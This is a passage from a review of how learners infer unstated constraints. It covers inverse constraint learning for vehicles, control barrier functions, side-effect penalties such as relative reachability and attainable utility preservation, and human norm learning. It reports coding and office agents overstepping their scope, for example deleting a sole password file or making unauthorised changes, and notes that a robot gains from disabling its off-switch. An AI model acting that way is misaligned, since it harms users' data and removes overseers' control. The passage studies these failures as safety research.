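The true tube was larger for the less agile car, and the learned sets resembled the tubes for both versions. The evidence for this is mainly visual, because the reported scores are labelled as a comparison with the obstacle itself. The researchers attribute the classification errors to poor coverage in parts of the space. More tasks would have helped, but the learner has to train a policy for each one, which made using more than about 200 impractical. The network's output also couldn't go above 1, so the researchers counted every state scoring over 0.6 as forbidden. A safe state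 that demonstrators rarely visit could also score over 0.6.

The experiment suggests that earlier researchers didn't notice the problem because they mostly used agile systems, for which the tube and the failure set are nearly the same. The two are also nearly the same for people walking on a lawn, because a walker can stop within a step.

### Giving the rule to a different vehicle

Liu and colleagues see constraints as having an advantage over penalties because a forbidden state stays forbidden whatever the dynamics. That is true of a tree, but the tube around it, meaning the states from which the vehicle can no longer avoid hitting it, changes with the vehicle. Qadri and colleagues analyzed in theory what this means for transfer, but did not run transfer experiments.

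A constraint learned from a demonstrator that turns poorly makes a more agile learner too cautious. If the demonstrations come from the truck in the table, the learned rule requires 50 metres of clear road at 20 m/s, though a car needs only 25. At 25 metres from the wall, the car would have to slow unnecessarily to 14 m/s. In a forest, the truck's tubes might close a gap between two trees that the car could drive through, possibly leaving no permitted route.

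In the other direction, a learner is in danger if it only checks whether its current state is forbidden. The car's rule permits 20 m/s at 30 metres, but a truck that relies on this will hit the wall. The truck has to plan ahead with its own dynamics so that it never enters the car's tube. If the demonstrator is so agile that its tube equals the failure set, the lemma shows that the learner loses nothing by avoiding the whole tube.

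For a demonstrator that is only moderately agile, Qadri and colleagues expect a clumsier learner to be too cautious again, because it has to avoid every state that would carry it into the demonstrator's tube. But the braking example involves no extra caution, since a truck at 20 m/s needs 50 metres to stay out of the car's tube, which is its own stopping distance. The same holds whenever the demonstrator's vehicle can do everything the learner's can, as in their experiment, where the less agile car had the same controls with tighter limits. If the demonstrator can't avoid failure from a state, neither can the learner, so the learner gives up no safe states by avoiding it. The extra caution appears when each vehicle can do something the other can't, for example if one brakes well and the other swerves well.

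Malik and colleagues' transfer to a clumsier body, the Ant with two disabled legs, worked. Training on position alone, as they did for the point robot, may help because a learner without speed data can't learn a rule that depends on speed, though they don't discuss this reason. In the braking example, slow cars drive right up to the wall, so every position in front of it appears in the recordings at some speed, and only the wall itself is missing. Qadri and colleagues similarly suggest learning constraints from features chosen not to depend on the dynamics. However, a learner without speed data could never discover a speed limit.

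### Combining demonstrators with different abilities

As a remedy, they propose that future work collect demonstrations from several vehicles, learn a set from each, and forbid only the states that all the sets contain. Each learned set contains the failure set, so their intersection does too, but it excludes states from which only some of the vehicles cannot avoid failure.

How much combining vehicles helps depends on how they differ. Combining the car's tube with the truck's gives the car's tube, and adding more trucks changes nothing. Suppose instead that one vehicle can brake at 8 m/s² but can't swerve, and another can't brake but can accelerate sideways at 8 m/s². To miss a tree, the second has to move 1 metre sideways, which takes half a second.

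| Speed | Distance needed to brake | Distance needed to swerve | Forbidden by the intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 1 m | 2 m | within 1 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 10 m | within 10 m |

The intersection is smaller than either tube, but it still reaches 10 metres in front of the tree. It would shrink to the tree only if, from every other state, at least one of the vehicles could escape.

Intersecting the sets also removes many of the false bans that poor coverage causes. But if even one set mistakenly omits something that is truly forbidden, the intersection permits it. The proposal appears to have no published test. Yue and colleagues, also in 2025, described the transfer of constraints to new environments as largely unexplored.

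A similar strategy has worked for learning rewards. As Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, earlier research showed that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can be enough to identify a reward that transfers. Their method chooses the dynamics by trying each available version of the environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then collecting demonstrations in the version that should reveal most about what is still uncertain. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. The result doesn't carry over directly to tubes, because even with two different vehicles, limited brakes keep both from entering some of the ground in front of the wall at speed.

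Another approach is to model the demonstrator's vehicle. When the form of the rule is known, Zhang and colleagues include the dynamics in the optimality conditions as separate terms with their own multipliers. Suppose a learner knows that the rule limits position, and sees a car brake as hard as it can from 25 metres away and stop at the wall. The constraint's multiplier is positive only where the car touches the limit, at the end. The multipliers on the dynamics carry its effect back to the start of the braking, so the learner can explain the manoeuvre without concluding that anything in front of the wall is forbidden. Their neural version can't do this properly, because it treats each step separately.

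### When the tube is the useful answer

A robot that has to stay safe needs to know the tube anyway, because avoiding the failure set alone leaves no warning. Yang and Sibai take advantage of this in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*. A control barrier function B gives each state a number, which is zero or more where the system can be kept safe. From each of these states, at least one action must satisfy

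dB/dt + αB ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant. This lets B fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative.

For the braking car, B can be d − v²/(2b), the gap left after an emergency stop. With α = 1 per second, a car with b = 8 m/s² travelling at 20 m/s may keep its speed at 45 metres from the wall but may not accelerate. At 35 metres it must brake at 4 m/s² or more, and at 25 metres it must brake at the full 8 m/s². A safety filter checks each action from a controller designed without regard to safety, and replaces any action that violates the condition with the nearest one that satisfies it.

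Engineers can compute B when they know the failure set, but Yang and Sibai want to learn B when nobody has specified that set. Their method starts with the dynamics, safe demonstrations and a reference controller that does the task without regard to safety. It repeatedly runs the controller with a filter based on the current constraint, then retrains the constraint to separate the resulting states from the demonstrated ones. It then uses the learned constraint to label new trajectories as safe or unsafe, and trains B, a neural network, on these labels. Since an ideal constraint learner recovers the tube, states from which failure is inevitable should already be labelled unsafe.

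They tested this on four simulated systems. The table compares it with a network trained on the true labels. A run counts as a failure if it enters the failure set and as a success if it reaches the goal.

| System | Failures, inferred labels | Successes, inferred labels | Failures, true labels | Successes, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0% | 80.6% | 0% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
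| Car with limited turning | 1.8% | 97.6% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 77.2% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

ROCBF, an earlier method that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe, failed in 69% of runs with the car and 75% with the quadrotor. Some of the new method's failures with the quadrotor came from a training shortcut that searched a coarse grid of controls. Without the shortcut, failures fell to 9.3% and successes rose to 87.6%, but training took about 25% longer.

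The tests suited the method because the demonstrators were programs, and in at least some of the tests they used the same reference controller as the learner, changing its actions only for safety. Yang and Sibai note that if a demonstrator departs from the controller for any other reason, the learner may count the states it skipped as unsafe. Because the point robot's demonstrations were concentrated around the obstacle, the learner also marked the open ground further away as forbidden. Results also depended heavily on the score above which a state counted as unsafe, and the researchers chose different values for different systems.

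The resulting function fits only the body it was trained for. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one filter for several two-armed robots by giving the network a description of each robot's links and joints. This time they specified the failure set, contact with an obstacle, and the network had to learn each robot's tube. Without a filter, 64.1% of runs ended in a collision. With it, the rate was 39.8% for robots used in training and 49.8% for robots that were not, though collisions became more common for one of the latter. So learning how the tube changes from one body to another is hard even when the failure set is given.

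A filter can also help an observer find the rule. In *Inverse Safety Filtering*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) have robots infer constraints from other robots' filtered actions by working backwards through the filter. They proved that the inference converges under certain conditions and tested it on four-legged robots. In the braking example, suppose an observer knows how hard the car can brake and how its filter works, and sees the car slow from 20 m/s at exactly 4 m/s². If the driver wanted to keep going, the filter must have set that deceleration, and the observer can work out that the wall is 35 metres ahead.

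## The unbroken vase: inferring which side effects to avoid

The learners described so far all watch somebody act or have recordings of it. A household robot on its first day may see only the house as people have left it. Shah and colleagues (2019) show that a learner can infer some prohibitions from the state of the house alone. In their main example, Alice tells a robot to go to the purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the shortest route. She has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. Somebody who didn't mind breaking vases would probably have broken it by now, so the robot should go around it.

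Breaking the vase would be a side effect, a change to the world that the task doesn't require and the stated goal doesn't mention. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) point out in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that a robot may see the scratch it has left on a wall without knowing that anybody minds. Some side effects are welcome, so a robot that avoids all of them will be less useful than it could be.

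### Adding up the possible pasts

Shah and colleagues call their method Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. It assumes that Alice is noisily rational and that her reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases, whether she is standing on a carpet, and which door she is at. The learner has to find the weights, θ. If it had a recording of her trajectory τ, this would be ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, because it could calculate how probable the trajectory is for any θ:

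p(τ | θ) = p(first state) × product over the steps of: p(action | state, θ) × p(next state | state, action)

But the learner has only the last state, s₀. It therefore adds up the probabilities of all the trajectories that could have led there:

p(s₀ | θ) = sum of p(τ | θ) over all trajectories τ that end in s₀

It then looks for the θ that makes s₀ most probable, with a prior that favours weights near zero.

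Suppose Alice has crossed the room once. The direct route takes four steps and breaks the vase, while the way round takes six steps and spares it. Each step costs her 1, and a broken vase costs her w. The two routes have rewards of −4 − w and −6, so the probability that the vase is still intact afterwards is

e^(−6) / (e^(−6) + e^(−4−w)) = 1 / (1 + e^(2−w))

| Cost of a broken vase to Alice (w) | Chance that the vase is intact after one crossing | After three crossings |
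|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% |

After one crossing, the intact vase favours w = 5 over w = 0 by a factor of 8. After three, it is about 510. If a carpet covered both routes, the vase would be equally likely to survive whatever Alice thought of carpets, so the learner could infer nothing about her view of them.

The chance of an intact vase keeps rising with the penalty w, so maximum likelihood alone would make w infinite. The same tendency leads other learners to forbid everything they haven't seen, but here the prior limits it. With a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the best estimate of w is 2 after one crossing and 3.1 after three. A robot with the same penalty for each step as Alice would then rate a two-step detour as equal to breaking the vase in the first case and better in the second.

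A real room allows far more than two routes. Shah and colleagues start from the formula that inverse reinforcement learning uses to adjust θ for a single recorded trajectory. They average this adjustment over all possible pasts, weighting each past by its probability given the present state and the current θ. In a small grid, they can calculate the average exactly without listing every past. The calculation requires the features and the dynamics. Without the dynamics, the learner couldn't tell what Alice caused from what would have happened anyway.

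The inferred reward usually favours leaving everything as it is, because the learner assumed that Alice was aiming for something like the present state. To get the robot to act, Shah and colleagues add the reward for its task, multiplied by an adjustable weight.

### Penalising change in general

Another approach is to penalise change itself, without trying to find out what Alice wants. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the robot a total reward at each step of

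r − β × d(current state, baseline state)

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the robot has moved the world from some baseline, and β sets how much that matters. They compare a robot that could save a little time by walking through a vase with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the small gain from the shortcut but not the large reward for the omelette.

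A simple choice for d is how hard it has become to get back to the baseline. But if the robot breaks one vase, getting back is already impossible and the penalty is at its maximum, so breaking another hundred costs nothing more. Krakovna and colleagues instead use relative reachability, which counts how many states the robot has made harder to reach:

d = average over all states s of: max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(current, s))

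Here R(x, s) is 1 if the robot can get from x to s and 0 if it can't. (In another version, R is smaller the longer the robot takes to get there.) Suppose a room has ten vases and a state is a list of which ones are intact. From the state with all ten intact, the robot can reach all 1,024 combinations. Breaking one vase makes half of them unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking all ten gives 0.999. So the measure distinguishes one broken vase from ten, although the tenth adds only 0.001.

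The baseline matters as much as the measure. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot will try to stop people from changing things. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the robot takes it off the belt so that nobody can eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot never acted, the robot may undo its own work. Krakovna and colleagues rewarded a robot for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. The robot collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

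*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step. This baseline can still miss side effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means crashing. The crash would spill the coffee in the car, so the robot gets no penalty for spilling it.

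The method of Turner and colleagues, attainable utility preservation, replaces reachable states with goals. The designer gives the robot a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random, and the robot tracks how well it could do on each if it switched to that goal. Its reward for taking action a in state s is

r(s, a) − λ × (sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|) / (sum over i of Qᵢ(s, nothing))

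where Qᵢ is the most it could still earn on auxiliary reward i. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, worth 10, 6 and 4 if the robot does nothing. If breaking a vase changes these to 10, 1 and 5, the changes add up to 6, which is 0.3 of the total of 20. With λ at 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used, breaking the vase costs the robot 0.2.

Attainable utility preservation also penalizes making a goal easier. A robot that disables its off-switch can do better on almost every goal, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it. In five small grid tests, attainable utility preservation avoided the side effect every time, while relative reachability failed the off-switch and conveyor-belt tests. Turner and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of baseline and the penalty on gains, and expect relative reachability to pass if it makes the same choices. Five random auxiliary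 rewards were enough, which suggests that breaking or blocking things tends to interfere with many goals at once.

In both papers, the designer has to set the weight on the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, a score nobody could compute for a real robot. In Turner and colleagues' tests, a λ above 1 kept the robot from reaching its goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses this by adjusting the weight while the agent runs, with formal guarantees on how often the agent exceeds its limits. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) extends attainable utility preservation from small grids to SafeLife, a game with randomly generated levels in which disturbances can spread unpredictably. Its single auxiliary reward comes from a network that learned to compress observations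 made during random exploration.

### Vases, trains, apples and batteries

Shah and colleagues built a set of small grid rooms to compare their method with relative reachability, a cruder penalty on any change in the room's features, and a robot that follows only its stated goal.

| Room | Stated goal only | Penalty on any change | Relative reachability | Simulating the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
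| Vase on Alice's route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, goal mentions the train | succeeds | only if the penalty is small | only if the penalty is small | succeeds |
| Batteries, goal leaves out the train | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Distant vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

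In the first room, the learner correctly inferred that Alice dislikes broken vases. It also gave carpets a small positive weight, because most of her possible routes happened to cross them.

In the second room, a toy train runs round a track and breaks if anyone steps on it. The robot with the crude penalty broke the train immediately, because a broken train's position no longer changes. The method of Shah and colleagues did not interfere with the train. The train moves regardless of what Alice wants, so giving weight to any particular position doesn't make the present state more probable. Krakovna and colleagues had expected this method to interfere with moving things too, because it takes the starting state as its baseline.

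The apple room has three apple trees and a basket, which was empty when Alice started and now holds two apples. The robot has no stated goal. It simulates the past, infers that Alice wants apples in the basket, and continues picking them. Shah and colleagues aren't sure this is desirable, since a robot might carry out an inferred task instead of the one Alice gave it.

The battery room is the clearest case of a wanted side effect. The train stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery, and nobody replaces used batteries. Alice started with two spare batteries and now one is left, and the train is still running. In the harder version, the robot's only stated goal is to be at the purple door, though Alice also wants the train kept running.

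Using up a battery is irreversible, so both penalties discourage it. In the easier version, where the stated goal mentions the train, the reward can outweigh a small penalty. The harder version has no such reward, so the train runs down. Attainable utility preservation wasn't part of the comparison, but Shah and colleagues make the same objection to it. The omelette example relies on a reward for the omelette, so it doesn't help when the designer has forgotten to include the omelette in the stated goal.

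The robot that simulated the past picked up the battery, put it in the train and otherwise stayed at the door. It could do this because Alice had left evidence of something she did, as well as of things she avoided. The missing battery and the running train show that she used a battery herself, much as recordings of people baking show that opening the oven is allowed.

The learner didn't identify exactly why Alice did it. It inferred both that she wants the train to run and that she doesn't want spare batteries, because either preference would have left the room in nearly the same state. A robot with these weights would have an incentive to get rid of batteries even after the train no longer needed them.

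In the last room, the distant vase is on the robot's route but not on Alice's. The robots with penalties leave it intact because breaking it is irreversible, while the robot that simulated the past breaks it. If passing the vase would have taken Alice ten extra steps, then in the two-route model she would have left it intact more than 99.99% of the time even if she didn't care about it. The intact vase is therefore almost no evidence that she cares, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.00005.

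Shah and colleagues designed each room to show one property, so the number of successes doesn't measure how often either approach would work in a real house. For every method, they also tuned the balance between the task and the penalty or inferred reward.

### When the learner doesn't know where Alice started

In these tests the learner knew Alice's starting point, which a real robot usually wouldn't. Shah and colleagues repeated them with a learner that considered every starting state equally likely, and the robot now avoided breaking the distant vase. If Alice had started at the purple door, her shortest path to her own goal, the black door, would have gone through the vase, so the fact that it was intact became evidence that she cared about not breaking it.

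The two-route example shows the size of the effect. The table compares an Alice who values an intact vase at 5 with one who doesn't care whether it breaks.

| What the learner knows about Alice's starting point | Factor in favour of caring |
|---|---|
| The vase was on her direct route | 8.0 |
| The vase was far from her route | 1.0 |
| Either is equally likely | 1.7 |

Uncertainty moves the factor towards the middle. It strengthens the evidence from a distant vase and weakens the evidence from one on her route. In the first room, Shah and colleagues did find a smaller penalty on broken vases. The false weight on carpets also nearly disappeared there, because many of the newly considered routes didn't cross any.

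Shah and colleagues say the learner improved in the last room because knowing the starting point had made it rely too heavily on a few trajectories. But Alice really did start far from the vase, so the robot reached the right answer by considering journeys she never made. It would have spared the vase even if she hadn't cared about it, so its caution happened to be right but didn't come from knowing her preferences.

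The learner also has to assume how long Alice has been active. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little about her, because one or two actions could serve many goals. Assuming too long a time does little harm to inferred prohibitions, since a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence that somebody is taking care of it. But it distorts inferences about what the robot should do. If the learner assumes that Alice picked only two apples in 100 steps, it infers that she doesn't want apples very much. If it assumes that the train is still running after 100 steps with only one battery used, it has to infer that she waited until the 98th step to put the battery in, which doesn't fit any sensible wish.

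### Two opposite errors

A general penalty forbids changes that people want, while a learner that relies on traces misses harms that nobody had occasion to cause. As with other demonstrations, more varied errands could help with the missed harms, because some might have taken Alice past the vase.

Watching more errands wouldn't always help. Shah and colleagues mention that people want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but it contains oxygen whether or not anyone tries to keep it there. A learner that infers preferences from how people's actions shaped the present therefore can't infer this one, however long it watches. A penalty on irreversible change would protect the oxygen without any evidence that people want it.

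A robot could combine the two approaches, relying on the inferred reward where the simulated pasts provide evidence of Alice's wishes and on a general penalty where they don't. It would then use the battery, because Alice left good evidence that she approves, and avoid breaking the distant vase, because there is no evidence either way. Krakovna and colleagues suggest something close to this, giving each state a weight learned from people's feedback so that losing access to some states is penalized more than losing access to others. The combination would still prevent useful changes that nobody has made before, such as putting the first battery into a toy that has never run.

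Which error is worse depends on whether anyone can repair the result. People can usually restart a toy train that has run down, but they can't restore a broken vase. For harms that aren't safety-critical, Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method for asking people which side effects they mind. The designer sets how much task performance the robot may give up, and the robot reduces the unwanted side effects as far as it can within that limit. This also works when every option has some side effect, as when all the roads to a destination have puddles and a car will splash someone whichever road it takes.

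Another way to allow wanted changes is to penalise only changes for the worse. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) does this by comparing each action's value in imagined situations with that of doing nothing at that step. The learner must then reliably tell better from worse, or it may count disabling its off-switch as an improvement.

### Simulating the past with neural networks

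In a small grid, a computer can add up every possible past, but not for a robot whose state varies continuously. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, therefore sample pasts by running the simulation backwards. One network estimates which action probably led to the present state, and another estimates which state came before that action. The learner then repeats three steps:

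1. Simulate backwards from the observed state and add up the features of the resulting trajectories.
2. From the earliest states reached, simulate forwards using the behaviour that the current θ predicts, and add up the features again.
3. Raise the weights of features that are more common in the backward trajectories, and lower the weights of those that are more common in the forward ones.

If the learner's current estimate is that Alice wants the vase broken, the vase is intact in the backward trajectories and broken in the forward ones. Step 3 then lowers the reward for breaking it. Malik and colleagues make a similar comparison during training, but here the learner has to simulate the demonstrations.

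The method can copy some skills from very little information. From a single snapshot of HalfCheetah balancing on its front leg, it learned to balance too, though it sometimes fell over. On forward running, it averaged 4,591 points from one snapshot and 6,917 from ten, while the policy that supplied the snapshots scored 13,236. On backward running, a simpler method that rewarded states resembling the snapshot, without simulating the past, scored 12,443 points, more than twice as much as the full method.

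These results concern what to do and offer little evidence about what to avoid. Lindner and colleagues tested side effects only in the grid rooms of the 2019 paper, where they supplied the features by hand. The neural method behaved the same way as the exact method, including in the room with the distant vase, where it inferred nothing significant about whether to break vases.

The simpler method failed in the first room because it rewards whatever it observes. The room's feature was the number of broken vases, which was zero, so the method gave it no weight. Lindner and colleagues think the method would probably have worked if the feature had counted intact vases instead. The full method avoids the problem by comparing what is there with what would have been there if Alice had wanted something else.

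The backward simulation also became unreliable after about ten steps, as small errors built up. In the vase example, most of the evidence comes from the number of times Alice could have broken the vase, so a learner that can look back only a short way misses much of that evidence. Lindner and colleagues also note that several people usually share a room, while the method attributes the room's state to one person. An intact vase may then show only that one of them stopped the others from breaking it.

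### Language-model agents and unstated limits

Language-model agents that manage files or calendars face the same problem as the robot at the purple door. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that work on these agents' side effects has mostly tested finished agents instead of training them to avoid harm. Several of these tests leave the limits unstated.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to do harmless jobs such as tidying a directory. One directory contained rubbish and an old file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system, and three of the four agents tested deleted that file. The researchers also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, through 76 scenarios twice, once with a passage stating what the agent was allowed to touch and once without. An agent that could infer the limits would do equally well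 without the passage.

| Model running in Claude Code | Out-of-scope actions, limits stated | Out-of-scope actions, limits unstated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0% of runs | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The size of the effect is uncertain. When Qu and colleagues also varied the wording, the files and other details, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. The software around the model mattered more. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, a tool that asks before continuing. Asking did not seem to hinder the agents, which completed slightly more of their tasks in OpenHands.

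Simulating the past wouldn't have saved the password file, because the rubbish was still in the directory too, and the file's survival was no better evidence that somebody wanted it than the rubbish's was. Someone who asks for a tidy-up also doesn't want everything left as it is. In a similar example from Lindner and colleagues, Bob's messy room doesn't show how clean he would like it, because he may have been too busy to clean. To tell the file from the rubbish, an agent has to know what password files are for, or ask.

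The people who write these tests also find it hard to decide what counts as an unwanted side effect. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made changes the user hadn't authorised in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these changes were guesses at what unclear requests meant, although the models were instructed to ask. On clear requests, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

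One task was to move a meeting that included outside partners, and the test counted sending them an updated invitation as a violation. Many people would want the partners to know. As in the battery room example, a test that treats every unrequested change as harmful also penalises changes people would welcome. The researchers describe their limits as a default that others can inspect and change, and also report results under more permissive rules.

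*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rates. In one of its tasks, a script has to add one file's contents to another without adding them twice if someone runs it again. An agent did this by emptying the first file. Recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95% of the tasks on average but avoided the harm in only 37%. Chen and colleagues chose the 150 tasks from cases in which an earlier agent had both succeeded and caused the harm. The results therefore show that more capable models often make the same mistakes, but not how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), whose reported results don't involve this selection, found that agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management cases.

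Two other tests are closer to inferring rules from evidence. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios with unstated requirements that an agent could discover by exploring its surroundings. The best model passed 48.3% of them, but the requirements range from privacy to accessibility, so the score doesn't measure side effects alone. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had agents watch a few demonstrations and work out which of 290 preferences applied to a new instruction, such as whether to wash or cut an apple. The agents found it harder to work out the preference than to act on it. Preferences they put into words carried over to unfamiliar rooms, while direct imitation did not.

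Penalties involve the same trade-off for language models as for robots in grids. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents from different teams could do each other favours, some of which risked harming an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. But agents also granted fewer favours overall, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and the success rate of the teams asking for help fell by the same amount. Automatic feedback about downstream errors seemed instead to help agents keep granting favours while finding safer ways to do them.

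## How people infer unstated rules

People also have to infer rules from what others don't do. A new employee who notices that nobody eats lunch at their desk has to guess whether doing so is forbidden, unpleasant or just unusual. Psychologists have tested how people make such guesses, mostly with invented languages and made-up rules so that participants couldn't already know the answer.

In *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017), Hsu, Horng and colleagues studied how people infer whether something that hasn't happened could still happen or never does. In two experiments, they varied how surprising an absence should be and asked participants what patterns they saw in the data. The participants' judgements of which absences were coincidences and which were part of a pattern fitted a simple Bayesian model in which less probable absences count for more, as in the lawn calculation.

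### Who chose the examples

English-speaking children hear both "I gave her the hat" and "I gave the hat to her". They hear "I donated a hat to the shop" but not "I donated the shop a hat", and adults rarely tell them that the last sentence is wrong. Children may have to infer this from never hearing it. In *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, Hsu and Griffiths (2016) tested whether adults make this kind of inference and whether it depends on where the sentences come from.

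In their first experiment, 22 people learned an invented language of three-word sentences, in which some verbs allowed one word order and others allowed two. One verb appeared 18 times in correct sentences, always in the same order, and six times in incorrect sentences with a different order. The researchers tested whether people would accept this verb in the remaining order, in which it had never appeared.

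Half the participants heard all the correct sentences from an adult and all the incorrect ones from a child. The other half took a quiz, guessing whether each sentence was correct and then seeing the answer. Both groups saw the same sentences. The first group overwhelmingly judged the missing sentence ungrammatical, while most of the quiz group judged it grammatical.

Both answers are reasonable. If the verb allowed both orders and the adult used them equally often, the chance of hearing only one of them in 18 correct sentences would be 1 in 262,144. But someone writing a quiz can leave a sentence out for any reason, so its absence isn't evidence about the grammar. Similarly, a gap in edited recordings may not be evidence about the people in them.

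Hsu and Griffiths found the same difference with 50 people and a language with more two-order verbs, and again with 80 people who learned when words could be contracted. Some of the difference may have arisen because the group with the speakers was stricter in general. In the first experiment, that group accepted the correct sentences with a two-order verb only about 70% of the time, while the quiz group always accepted them. The researchers did find an additional effect for the missing sentence, but the difference between the groups was only marginally significant when they removed the incorrect sentences from the speaker condition. All the participants were adults, so the experiments don't show that children learn this way.

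How examples are chosen also matters when people learn that something is not the case. *How do people learn from negative evidence* (Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues, 2015) reports three experiments showing that a negative example can make people more willing to generalise. Suppose a guide says that swallows carry a certain parasite and adds that frogs don't. The listener may conclude that the parasite affects birds in general if the guide picked the frog to be helpful, but a frog picked at random wouldn't suggest this.

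### Learning a rule from people who break it

People often learn a rule by hearing about violations of it. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) argues that they do this using the size principle, which also helps explain how people learn word meanings. If each example comes at random from everything a rule covers, any example that both a narrow and a broad rule cover is more probable under the narrow one. Repeated examples from one part of a broad category are therefore evidence for the narrow rule.

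Suppose a newcomer to a town is trying to infer its rule about litter. A narrow rule would forbid only dropping litter, while a broad one would also forbid walking past litter someone else dropped. Suppose also that there are ten situations where a person might drop litter and ten where a person might walk past it. Each example of someone getting into trouble for dropping litter has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/20 under the broad one, so it doubles the odds in favor of the narrow rule.

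| Examples, all of dropping litter | Factor in favour of the narrow rule | A 50% prior becomes | A 10% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 67% | 18% |
| 3 | 8 | 89% | 47% |
| 5 | 32 | 97% | 78% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.9% | 99% |

The factors are the same as for the lawn with p = 0.5, because half of all violations of the broad rule would be cases of walking past litter. But the conclusion is the opposite. Recordings of law-abiding people are a sample of what is permitted, so the absence of anyone crossing the lawn suggests that crossing is forbidden. Here the sample is a list of violations, and since nobody on it got into trouble for walking past litter, that is probably allowed.

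The inference again depends on how the examples were collected. The town's wardens can easily spot people who drop litter, but not people who fail to pick it up. If they report only what they notice, their reports will leave out people who walk past litter, whichever rule the town has.

A rule that forbids causing an outcome but not allowing it to happen is called act-based. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that in the 2016 experiments, one example of somebody intentionally causing the outcome was enough for participants to infer an act-based rule. In the table, one example only raises the probability of the act-based rule from 50% to 67%. The size principle would explain more of the result if the broad rule covered many more cases than the act-based one. For example, a person walks past far more litter than they drop. If nine in ten violations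 of the broad rule were cases of walking past litter, one example of dropping it would raise the probability from 50% to 91%.

Another possibility is that people expect rules to be act-based before they see any examples. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn this expectation because most of the rules they have met were act-based, though it could also be innate. Someone who starts out 90% sure that a new rule is act-based would be 95% sure after one example, even with the smaller factor of 2.

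People also have to infer whom a rule applies to. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) found that adults can work out from a few violations whether a rule applies broadly or only to some people. They also found that children do this in the same way by age seven. They conclude that a tribal bias isn't needed to explain why people learn rules that hold only within a group.

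### When no rule mentions the act

No set of examples covers everything a person might do. When the examples give no evidence about whether an act is allowed, the learner has only a prior assumption to go on. The learner can stay undecided about the rule but must still either do the act or not. So every learner has a default for such cases, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, tested two possible defaults. Under natural liberty, whatever no rule forbids is permitted. Under residual prohibition, whatever no rule permits is forbidden. They found that people who learned prohibitions tended to assume natural liberty, and people who learned permissions tended to assume residual prohibition.

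*Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 80 adults and added 40 more who learned obligations. Participants read about a farm with red, blue, yellow and green barns, where the mice have a rule book with only two rules, one about the red barn and one about the yellow barn. Participants rated whether a mouse may visit the green barn, which neither rule mentions. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 6.

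| What the two rules say | Green barn is permitted | Green barn is forbidden | Green barn is obligatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice may visit the red and yellow barns | 1.9 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
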